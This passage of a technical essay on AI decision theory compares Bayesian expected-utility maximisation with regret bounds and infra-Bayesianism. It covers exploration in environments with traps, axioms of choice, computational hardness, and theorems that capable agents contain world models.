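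The wrong prior in this experiment is extreme. If the world is risky with probability q, the better lever's expected reward is 0.7 − 10q, which falls below 0.3 once q exceeds 0.04. A greedy Bayesian who had learned which lever was better would therefore avoid it under any prior that put q above 0.04. A Bayesian who considered safe and risky worlds equally likely would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian, and would have lost a similar amount of reward in safe worlds.

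In a second experiment, the success rates can change in every round, anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 for lever 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for lever 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays lever 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It keeps playing lever 2 even if lever 1 gives higher rewards for a long time, because an adversary could be using those rewards to lure it into switching.

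Minimizing worst-case regret instead leads to a mixture of the two levers. Always playing lever 2 has a regret of 0.3 per round if the rates are 0.7 and 0.4, and always playing lever 1 has a regret of 0.5 if they are 0.3 and 0.8. An agent that plays lever 1 with probability q has regrets of 0.3(1 − q) and 0.5q, respectively. The worst-case regret is lowest when these are equal, at q = 0.375, where it is 0.1875. This mixture guarantees an average reward of 0.3625, compared with 0.4 for lever 2 alone.

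Aryal and colleagues emphasise that their agent has lower worst-case regret than the Bayesians they tested. Its worst-case regret is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian whose prior favours lever 1, but the mixture does better than either. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted rates would also choose lever 2. Their agent handles only small problems without states, so the experiments do not show how it would perform at long-term planning.

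### Guarantees that need no true hypothesis

Another approach drops the requirement that any hypothesis be true and instead compares the agent with a set of rival strategies. The mixture bound does this for forecasters, since it holds on every sequence relative to every hypothesis in the class. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics because it has not had time to work out the answers.

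"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.5 means anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices.

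Suppose a reasoner gave probability 0.5 to each sentence "digit n of π is a 7" for digits it has not yet computed. Its probabilities serve as prices, so a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true sells for 50 cents. About a tenth of the known digits are 7s. If that continues, a trader who sells a share in each sentence gains about 40 cents per share on average. To prevent unlimited profits, the reasoner has to move its prices towards 10 cents. This doesn't require any hypothesis about π to be true. Appel and Kosoy's market of bettors draws on the same idea.

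*Logical Induction* (2016) presents the theory as a counterpart to Solomonoff's for logical facts and as a first step towards agents that can reason about themselves. The theory's guarantees, like learnability, hold in the long run, and they give no uniform bound. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory does not give upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do or useful estimates of how much computation a task needs.

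Logical induction concerns beliefs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a related standard for choices. A hypothesis in this theory recommends an option in a decision problem and gives a reward to expect from it, but need not describe the environment. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards expected.

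This standard rules out the failure on alternating digits. The hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for action A is right every time, so the agent cannot settle on B, even without a model of the digits. The standard also applies when the environment contains other agents that predict the agent's choices. Oesterheld and colleagues characterise the strategies that several such agents can converge to when they interact. But testing every hypothesis infinitely often is reasonable only if each failed test does limited harm. In a world with traps, it exposes the agent to the same danger as the exploration that Cohen and colleagues studied.

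## What are the arguments for and against each standard?

The argument for regret bounds is that an agent should be judged by how well it does in the one environment it occupies. Kosoy has argued for them at length, partly in a 2018 discussion with critics. The main argument for averaging is consistency, because several sets of plausible axioms about choice imply that an agent acts as if it has a prior and maximizes expected utility. This argument goes back to Savage.

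### Success in the actual environment

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that an agent has learned a fact when it acts optimally given that fact, so learning which hypothesis is true means converging to optimal behaviour under that hypothesis. In the earlier example of the safe and risky levers, the Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 never finds out that the risky lever is good. By Kosoy's definition it has not learned its environment, although it has maximised expected utility.

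Regret bounds also show how much experience an agent needs to learn. Kosoy wants to use them to judge alignment proposals, because an AI that is supposed to learn human values must be able to get enough information in a practical amount of time. But if learning is defined by regret, an agent can, oddly, count as having learned which of two hypotheses is true without any evidence. This happens if lever 1 is best under both hypotheses and the agent always plays it.

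Kosoy also asks why a Bayes-optimal agent, which does well on average over many possible universes, should do well in the only one we observe, and why an algorithm that does well in ours should be Bayes-optimal. A Bayesian can answer that a prior summarizes what the agent knows about this universe, rather than describing a collection of real ones. If the prior gives the truth a reasonable weight w, the inequality R ≤ B/w limits the agent's regret. But expected utility theory allows w to be tiny, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show how badly AIXI can then behave.

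Another argument comes from human history. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, and their descendants write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee that holds across very different environments. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, rather than a simple core that works in a broad domain, selection for foraging would have been very unlikely to produce engineers.

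One critic compared intelligence with the human body, which can do a wide range of physical tasks but, the critic thought, has no simple core. Intelligence might likewise consist of many innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, a spine and jointed limbs with fingers, and that the rest mostly adds efficiency. Kosoy expected only a few innovations to matter for a coarse measure such as a regret bound that ignores logarithmic factors.

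The argument from history is too weak to support requiring a guarantee for every environment in a broad class. Foraging and engineering take place in the same universe, under the same physics, so a prior that suits this universe could explain success at both.

### Could evolution have found a good prior?

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point in the 2018 discussion. She considered a simple algorithm, resembling AIXI, that takes a prior as input and does well in our world with some simple prior. Evolution tries many priors, so it may produce animals with that one. Those animals would do well here, and the theory would not need to guarantee anything about other environments.

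Kosoy objected that a theory of intelligence misses something if it makes an agent's success in the actual world a coincidence. Simple priors often produce what Kosoy calls Bayesian paranoia, a fear that stops the agent from ever testing it. The hypothesis that raising its left arm will send it to hell, for example, is quite simple. Kosoy suspects that rationality includes some optimism. Scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, but had few other ways to make progress. (Their survival is weak evidence for optimism, since nobody would be left to record an experiment that destroyed the world.)

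Evolution can explain why animals have a good prior if a simple one exists, but it doesn't explain why a simple one exists. An agent with unlimited computing power could start out with the laws of physics, provided they are simple enough. No similar argument covers agents with limited computing power, so the Bayesian account is incomplete for them. One way to complete it would be to prove a regret bound for a class of environments that includes our world.

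Taylor also argued that an algorithm that seeks optimality in every environment may be unsafe in the real one. People dealt with nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals by thinking ahead, and they could not have tested theories of deterrence by starting wars. If an agent gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial, posterior sampling would have a 5 per cent chance of starting one each time it drew a hypothesis. Taylor preferred something closer to AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantee of optimality across a broad class of environments.

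Kosoy suggested a prior that favours environments in which agents can learn despite some errors. This looked like a hack to Taylor, because it would make the agent expect good luck in general. She wanted the agent's optimism to come from specific knowledge of how the world works.

Cohen's post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* discusses the theorem that persistent exploration leads to catastrophe. A reader asked why the lesson was not simply to prefer Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that one can say little in general about how much a Bayesian explores, since almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. Cohen still thought that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning against safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one. Cohen's practical advice was to have a person or another trusted entity do the exploring.

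### Patience instead of time

Kosoy's main defence against the safety objection is that "in the long run" has two meanings. The agents in Cohen's theorem only have to become optimal from their current position as time passes, so one that ruins itself on the first step can qualify. Kosoy instead lets the discount rate γ approach 1 and measures regret from the first step. The ruined agent then has a regret close to 1 at every γ, so it fails Kosoy's standard. A guarantee that takes effect late may also cover very little of what the agent values, because discounting gives later steps little weight.

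This answer works only for learnable classes, so it requires excluding at least one of the two environments in the two-button problem. Taylor saw no reason to exclude either and would have given up the guarantee instead. Kosoy considered requiring only that algorithms approach Bayes-optimality, but thought this would make it harder to explain why intelligent agents outcompete instinctive ones.

Kosoy hoped instead to assume that agents can safely explore each new layer of reality once they have studied the earlier ones. For example, experiments with small amounts of a substance might reveal the danger of large amounts. But Kosoy conceded that this may amount to little more than assuming that the prior is learnable. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, what an agent should do when there may be traps is a big open question for both classical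 and infra-Bayesian theory.

The two standards can conflict even without traps if the discount factor γ is fixed. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, point out that an agent that discounts rewards and follows its best strategy sometimes settles for an inferior option. The agent's expected total undiscounted regret therefore grows without limit.

In the example with the two levers, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.0005 per step on average over its prior. After two million steps its expected total loss is 1,000 and still rising, although its loss in discounted utility is only 0.0005. Francetich and Kreps compared six heuristics based on Bayes' rule. Two of them, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, usually perform better in research on long-run regret, but they can do badly for an agent that discounts. In a learnable class, the conflict between long-run regret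 and discounted utility disappears as γ approaches 1, because the Bayes-optimal agent explores more as it becomes more patient.

### What Savage's axioms establish

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) begins with an agent's preferences between acts, without assuming probabilities or utilities. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. One axiom requires a complete and transitive ranking of all acts. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, changing those shared outcomes does not change which act the agent prefers.

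Further axioms require the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and to choose which of two events to bet on regardless of the prize. The remaining axioms rule out indifference between everything and allow events to be divided finely enough to measure probabilities. For example, an agent that is indifferent between a bet on rain and a bet on 3 of 10 equally likely tickets gives rain a probability of 0.3. Savage proved that an agent that satisfies all the axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique prior and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit.

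The theorem does not restrict the agent's prior. An AIXI-like agent with a dogmatic prior can have coherent preferences, so showing that an agent is coherent does not answer Kosoy's question about success in our universe. The axioms also do not refute regret bounds, because in a countable learnable class, a Bayes-optimal agent that gives every environment positive weight maximises expected utility and has vanishing regret in each environment. The axioms do conflict with minimax regret and maximin when an agent uses either as its rule for choosing.

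In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy treats coherence theorems as evidence for expected utility, not proof of it. A few natural assumptions lead to a very narrow mathematical object, which is informative even if each assumption can be disputed. Kosoy doubts that any philosophical standard could have a watertight proof and gives more weight to the theories that expected utility supports. Regret bounds can gain support in the same way.

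### An option that changes the choice

Minimax regret violates a natural consistency requirement, because adding an option that the agent does not choose can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose we add to the three-act table an act d that pays 0 in s1 and 9 in s2.

| Act | Payoff in s1 | Payoff in s2 | Largest regret without d | Largest regret with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
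| b | 4 | 4 | 6 | **6** |
| c | 7 | 2 | **3** | 7 |
| d | 0 | 9 | – | 10 |

Adding d raises the best payoff in s2 from 4 to 9, so a, b and c each have 5 more regret there. Among pure acts, the minimax regret choice changes from c to b, and d has the highest maximum regret. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.8 on s1 still chooses a, and b is still the maximin choice.

Herman Chernoff raised this objection in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954) and considered it very serious. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest.

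Randomising does not remove the problem. Without d, the minimax policy plays a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. Adding an act that pays 0 in s1 and 6 in s2 changes these probabilities to 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, even though the minimax policy never uses the new act. The regret is then 3.6 in either state.

Minimizing the largest regret can produce circular preferences between pairs of acts. Let acts x, y and z pay (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) in three states. Between x and y, the largest regret is 1 for x and 2 for y, so the agent picks x. For the same reason, it prefers y to z and z to x. A trader could charge it 0.1 for each swap, and after three swaps it would hold the act it started with and be 0.3 poorer.

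An agent that applies minimax regret to whole policies avoids this loss. Going round the circle yields 0.3 less in every state than never trading, so its regret is 0.3 higher in every state, and the agent rejects it. But the agent has to foresee the sequence of offers, or at least include it among its hypotheses.

### Which requirement should give way?

Maximin avoids menu dependence, but its choice can change because of a payoff the agent receives whatever it does, as it did with the 10 extra units in s2 in the earlier windfall example. Given a few milder conditions, a rule that avoids both flaws has to average over some prior.

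Suppose the rule ranks acts completely and transitively by their payoffs, prefers an act that pays more in every state, and never reverses a strict preference because of an arbitrarily small change. If neither windfalls nor other options matter, the ranking of two acts depends only on the differences between their payoffs. For example, choosing between a and b is the same as choosing between (6, −4) and (0, 0).

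A list of differences is acceptable if the rule ranks it at least as high as the list that is zero in every state. If v and w are acceptable, so is v + w, because v + w ranks at least as high as w, and w ranks at least as high as zero. For any v, either v or −v is acceptable. The acceptable lists therefore fill exactly one side of a flat surface through zero. As in the proof of the minimax theorem, the tilt of this surface gives each state a weight. No weight is negative, because higher payoffs are better. These weights are a prior, and the rule ranks acts by their average payoff under it.

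John Milnor analyzed such conflicts in *Games Against Nature* (1954) for an agent that has no idea which state is true. He tested several decision rules against ten axioms and showed that no rule satisfies them all. The rules discussed here differ in which of three axioms they satisfy.

| Requirement | Averaging with equal probabilities | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new option does not change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | No |
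| A windfall in one state does not change the ranking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing a state twice does not change the ranking | No | Yes | Yes |

The last requirement counts against a Bayesian who expresses ignorance by giving every state equal probability. With probability ½ on each state, a averages 5 and b averages 4. If s2 is split into two states with identical payoffs, each of the three states gets probability ⅓, and b has the higher average, 4 to 3.33. Savage's agent avoids this by dividing the old probability of s2 between the two new states, but its prior must then do more than express ignorance.

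In *Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity* (2011), Jörg Stoye gives axioms that single out minimax regret and shows that it differs from maximin in satisfying a form of independence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives the act it chose or a fixed act that pays 0 in s1 and 10 in s2. The expected payoffs become (5, 5) for a, (2, 7) for b and (3.5, 6) for c. The coin halves every regret, so minimax regret still selects c, while maximin switches from b to a.

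Stoye's *Axioms for Minimax Regret Choice Correspondences* (2011) replaces full menu independence with a weaker condition. Adding an option must leave the choice unchanged if there is no state in which the new option is strictly better than all the old ones. The condition does not cover act d, which raises the best payoff in s2. Whether that justifies the switch from c to b depends on why one cares about regret. If regret measures how much payoff the agent loses through ignorance, then a new opportunity in s2 increases the loss from not knowing that s2 is true.

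Charles Manski defends minimax regret differently in *Actualist Rationality* (2011). He argues that a decision maker wants to choose well from the one menu it actually faces, so consistency across other menus has no value in itself. This defense is strongest for a single decision, because an agent that acts repeatedly does face many menus, as the trader's swaps show.

Menu dependence matters less in a learnable class. Removing other policies from the menu cannot raise a policy's regret, so a policy with regret of at most 0.01 in every environment still meets that bound on the smaller menu. If an agent would choose different policies from the larger and smaller menus, but both policies are on the smaller menu and have regret of at most 0.01, their values differ by at most 0.01 in any environment. The objection is more damaging where regret cannot vanish, as in single decisions and in classes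 with traps.

### Sets of priors and changes of plan

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a more moderate form of maximin in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Daniel Ellsberg's urn example shows why someone might want it. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

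No single prior fits both preferences, since the first requires the probability of black to be below ⅓ and the second requires it to be above ⅓. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in whether a yellow ball wins.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom so that it applies only when the agent mixes acts with a constant payoff. They also require the agent never to dislike hedging between two acts that it considers equally good. Together with some standard conditions, these axioms imply that the agent has a set of priors and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over that set. In the urn, the set contains every proportion of black and yellow balls, so the lowest chance of winning is ⅓ for a bet on red, 0 for a bet on black, and ⅔ for a bet on "black or yellow".

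Such an agent may abandon its plans. Suppose it will learn whether the ball is yellow before it must choose between red and black, and yellow wins either way. At the start, the best plan is to choose black if the ball is not yellow, since this amounts to betting on "black or yellow". Then the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every prior in its set by Bayes' theorem. The probability of red is now at least ⅓, while that of black may be zero, so the agent switches to red. Viewed from the start, this switch reduces the guaranteed chance of winning from ⅔ to ⅓.

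A Bayesian does not have this problem. A plan's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible observation, so a plan that is best overall is also best after every observation with positive probability.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restore consistency in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) by requiring the set of priors to contain every combination of a permitted probability for the observation and a permitted belief after it. For the urn, this adds a distribution in which the ball is certain to be red, because one prior says the ball is never yellow and another says it is certainly red if it is not yellow. The agent must now guard against this distribution even though it knows that only a third of the balls are red. "Black or yellow" then guarantees nothing and "red or yellow" guarantees ⅓, which reverses the preference that motivated the theory.

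The agent can instead choose a whole policy at the start and keep to it. Infra-Bayesian updating makes later evaluations agree with that choice by tracking utility in branches that did not occur. Critics can object that payoffs the agent can no longer receive then influence its actions.

Minimax regret raises the same issue. Suppose an agent plans to choose b from the four-act menu and first declines d. If it then recalculates regret for the remaining acts, it switches to c, which has a regret of 7 against the original menu. If it instead measures regret from the start, as agents do throughout this theory, it still chooses b.

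### Which standard is easier to compute?

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even approximating a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard if there are traps, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. This holds even when the hypotheses are deterministic and their number, which may grow with the size of the problem, does not grow exponentially. With 10 deterministic hypotheses, a planner needs to consider at most 1,023 sets of hypotheses that might remain consistent with the evidence, but with 200 there are too many sets to list.

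A construction from logic shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a formula with n variables and m clauses. Each clause states a value for each of three different variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its stated value. An example is "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". Each clause is a hypothesis, and all are equally likely. The agent sets one variable at each of n stages. As soon as it satisfies the clause that is the true hypothesis, it enters a state with reward 1 forever. If it sets every variable without satisfying that clause, it gets reward 0 forever.

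Each hypothesis is a deterministic environment with only n + 2 states. An agent that knew the clause could easily satisfy it, but one that doesn't know the clause must choose a value for every variable. As γ approaches 1, the expected utility of its choices approaches the share of clauses they satisfy. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy therefore means satisfying as many clauses as possible, which is NP-hard. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of choices.

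Tossing a coin at each stage satisfies any given clause with probability ⅞, so it has a regret of about ⅛ under every hypothesis. Johan Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy a noticeably larger share of the clauses, even when some choice satisfies all of them. Minimising worst-case regret is no easier, since a policy's worst-case regret is never below its average regret.

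Even deciding whether the class is learnable is NP-hard. If some choice of values satisfies every clause, it gives vanishing regret everywhere. If none does, every policy leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, so its average regret is at least 1/m in the limit as γ approaches 1.

The difficulty largely disappears if mistakes are reversible. If the agent can return to the first stage after failing, it can set every variable to true on the first pass and to false on the second. With 50 variables, this satisfies any clause within about 100 steps. An exact Bayesian might finish in fewer steps by choosing a better order, but the difference becomes negligible as γ approaches 1.

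The contrast between intractable Bayesian planning and efficient low-regret algorithms thus comes partly from comparing classes with traps to classes without them. Kosoy notes that for Markov decision processes with few states and no irreversible transitions, algorithms can approach Bayes-optimality in polynomial time. There are similar results for some larger processes with a simple mathematical structure. But the priors in these results usually do not favour simple hypotheses, and they are not rich enough to describe the real world. In a comment in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that deep reinforcement learning also has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior, although nobody yet knows how to describe that prior or the rate at which the regret vanishes.

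A standard can still serve as an ideal when it is computationally hard to meet. Nobody can calculate perfect play from every chess position, but perfect play still defines what counts as a mistake. Hardness limits how closely a real agent can approach the ideal, and a theory meant to guide design needs criteria for which approximations are acceptable.

For problems with traps, Kosoy has suggested optimism about uncertainty that the agent can resolve with little loss and pessimism about uncertainty that it can resolve only with a large loss. In one version, every hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true. The agent explores using only actions that are on the lists of all the remaining hypotheses, and what it learns may rule out some hypotheses and make more actions available. Checking whether this process uncovers an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the numbers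 of states and hypotheses, but Kosoy left open what regret bounds the process would give.

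## Can the theorem that capable agents have world models be stated both ways?

Savage's theorem assigns beliefs to any agent with coherent preferences, but those beliefs may be false. Other theorems show that an agent that performs well on enough different tasks must contain a correct model of its environment. Researchers have derived versions of this claim from maximal expected utility, from low regret on every task and from low average regret, so the claim is a good test of whether a result proved under one standard carries over to another. The answer depends much on what the regret is bounded or averaged over. In most of these theorems it is a set of goals in one environment, whereas Bayesian regret averages over environments.

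### The good regulator theorem

The oldest version comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to the random state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome. A thermostat, for example, responds to changes in the weather, and the outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby define regulation as successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible, so that the outcome is as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state.

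A regulator is not optimal if, in some state, it tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome is already more probable overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states, where the regulator tosses such a coin in one of them. One outcome then has probability 5/6 and the other 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Without the coin toss, the outcome is always the same and the entropy is zero. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity.

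They call the regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states, and they conclude that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But a regulator that does the same thing in every state can also count as a model, since a constant function is still a function. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this definition is far too permissive for the theorem to provide any evidence that agents need internal models. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the exact state of the system. And predictability is a strange measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C) would count as successful.

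### A memory equivalent to the posterior

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, replaced low entropy with high expected utility and gave the agent a limited memory. The agent receives data X about a system S, stores a summary M and loses access to X. It then receives further data Y and acts. Wentworth proves that M is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior for S given X, apart from how the agent encodes it, if three conditions hold:

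- The agent's choices maximise expected utility.
- M contains as little information as optimal choices allow.
- Y can present the agent with a wide range of decision problems. For any two different posteriors, some Y must make different choices optimal.

The proof compares two possible sets of data. If they lead to the same posterior, the same choices are optimal whatever Y turns out to be, so distinguishing them would waste memory. If they lead to different posteriors, different choices are optimal for some Y, and an agent that had stored the same summary for both would lose utility.

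For example, suppose an agent sees ten flips of a coin and initially considers all biases equally likely. It will later hear a price for a ticket that pays 1 if the next flip is heads. The posterior depends only on the number of heads, h, so the agent needs 11 memory states for the 1,024 possible sequences. The ticket is worth (h + 1)/12, and for any two values of h there is a price at which the agent should buy in one case and refuse in the other. If the price is always 0.5, however, the agent only needs to remember which side came up more often, so two memory states are enough.

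A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* thought the original theorem's use of entropy was a serious flaw, because a regulator could minimise entropy by doing nothing while the streets reliably filled with rubbish. Wentworth replied that one can turn utility into entropy by defining a new outcome that contains more random coin flips when utility is lower. This works for the entropy that remains once utility is known, but total entropy also includes uncertainty about utility itself. A regulator that always gets utility −1 has a total entropy of 1 bit. A regulator that gets 0 or −1.9 with equal probability has higher expected utility, but also a higher total entropy of 1.95 bits.

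Wentworth's theorem uses the averaging standard. M keeps exactly the information that X provides about S, but the accuracy of the resulting posterior depends on the prior. An agent with a dogmatic prior would satisfy the theorem by storing its dogmatic beliefs efficiently. The theorem also requires exact optimality, so it does not cover an agent that is good but not optimal.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

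*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces optimality with a regret bound and needs no prior. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no rewards. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.

The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals such as "eventually reach state s and take action a, then be in state s′ at the next step". A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

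A bounded agent has a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal ψ of depth at most n, it must satisfy

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability with which any policy achieves ψ).

So δ limits regret as a share of the best possible result. If the best policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues show how an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and call that transition a success. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal:

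- take action a first, then make N attempts with at most k successes, or
- take action b first, then make N attempts with more than k successes.

The agent can always return to s for another attempt, so its best chance on the first alternative is the probability that N independent attempts yield at most k successes. It must choose an alternative with its first action, before making any attempts, so it cannot learn p by trying. As the observer raises k from 0 to N, an optimal agent switches from b to a at the median number of successes, which is close to pN. Dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of p. The observer only needs to see the agent's first action for each k.

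An agent with regret may switch a little too early or too late. Since N attempts require a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.5, 25 attempts (depth 51) and no failures relative to the best policy, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The actual error is smaller, because an optimal agent switches at 12 or 13 successes, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. The table shows how the bound for p = 0.5 depends on depth and failure rate.

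| Failure rate δ | Depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate must encode the transition probability p accurately if it achieves that rate on every sufficiently deep goal. The error bound is weaker relative to p for rare transitions. At depth 51 and δ = 0, a transition with probability 0.01 has an error bound of 0.02, twice its probability, so the agent may treat it as impossible.

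Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only goals that its next action must achieve. It only needs to know which action is best. If all actions have the same transition probabilities, every choice is optimal, so we can't infer those probabilities from the agent's choices.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent plans with a model. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This resembles Savage's theorem, but with weaker assumptions about rationality. The recovered model's accuracy therefore comes from the assumption of low regret in the true environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) supports this by showing that if an agent falls short of the regret bound on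 a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect model under which the same behaviour would meet a bound of the same kind.

### Agents that fail completely at some goals

The definition of a bounded agent covers every goal up to a given depth, so a complete failure on even one goal makes the bound uninformative. Richens and colleagues tested agents that violate this definition. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Each agent built a transition model from this experience and planned with it. The extraction procedure, a simpler variant of the one above, used only the agent's choices.

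Whatever the amount of training and the depth of the goals, the agents failed completely at some goals (δ = 1). The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with these average errors:

| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
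| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals made little difference for the agents trained for only 500 steps, presumably because their models were poor. Low average regret was enough for a fairly accurate reconstruction in this small environment. But these agents were built with world models, so the experiment tested the extraction procedure, not whether an agent built without a model would develop one.

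### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see the state. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives of an either-or goal achieves at least half the best success rate without knowing anything about p, so the extension requires δ below ½. The observer looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to favour action a over action b. With p = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0, Cifuentes's error bound is 0.18 instead of 0.1.

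The result for hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, the agent can move at random. It will eventually reach s and take action a as often as the goal requires, and no policy has a better chance of success. The agent only needs to know which alternative is more probable, which depends on p.

Cifuentes points out that this relies on how the goals are defined. The goals refer to true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. They also have no time limit, and a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, recovery can fail completely. For example, in an environment where every state looks the same, an agent with such goals can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

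Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at. In the original proof, a goal such as "at most k successes in N attempts" combines a huge number of sequences. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures. If p is 0.2, an optimal agent prefers seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures (0.17). These two choices show that p lies between about 0.188 and 0.203. For goals of depth n, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n. This version requires a deterministic agent that is optimal or has δ below ½.

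### From every goal to the average goal

The experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that low average regret might be enough to imply that an agent has a world model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2026) proves a version of this for agents that may randomise. The average gives equal weight to every combination of a state, an action, a next state and a threshold k.

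An either-or goal is a bet between two alternatives with success probabilities u and 1 − u. Let m be the distance of u from ½. If the agent chooses the worse alternative with probability w, its regret as a share of the best success rate is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

When u is 0.9, a regret of 0.1 means the agent chooses wrongly with probability 0.11. When u is 0.51, always choosing wrongly produces a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore limits mistakes on bets with a clear favourite but permits almost any behaviour on nearly even bets. Nearly even bets occur only for k close to pN, so mistakes on them add little error to the estimate of p.

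Write δ̄ for the average regret. For N attempts, one form of Nayebi's bound is

average error of the recovered probabilities ≤ 1.73/√N + 1.5 δ̄ + a term of order 1/N.

With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the first two terms add up to 0.047.

In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error vanishes as goals get deeper, even if the failure rate stays at 0.9. In Nayebi's bound, the term 1.5 δ̄ remains at any depth. Some such term is unavoidable. Suppose an agent is right about 98 per cent of transitions, but bets at every threshold as if the other 2 per cent, which are impossible, were certain. Its regret on those bets is 1, so its average regret is about 0.02. The recovered probabilities for those transitions are wrong by 1, however deep the goals are.

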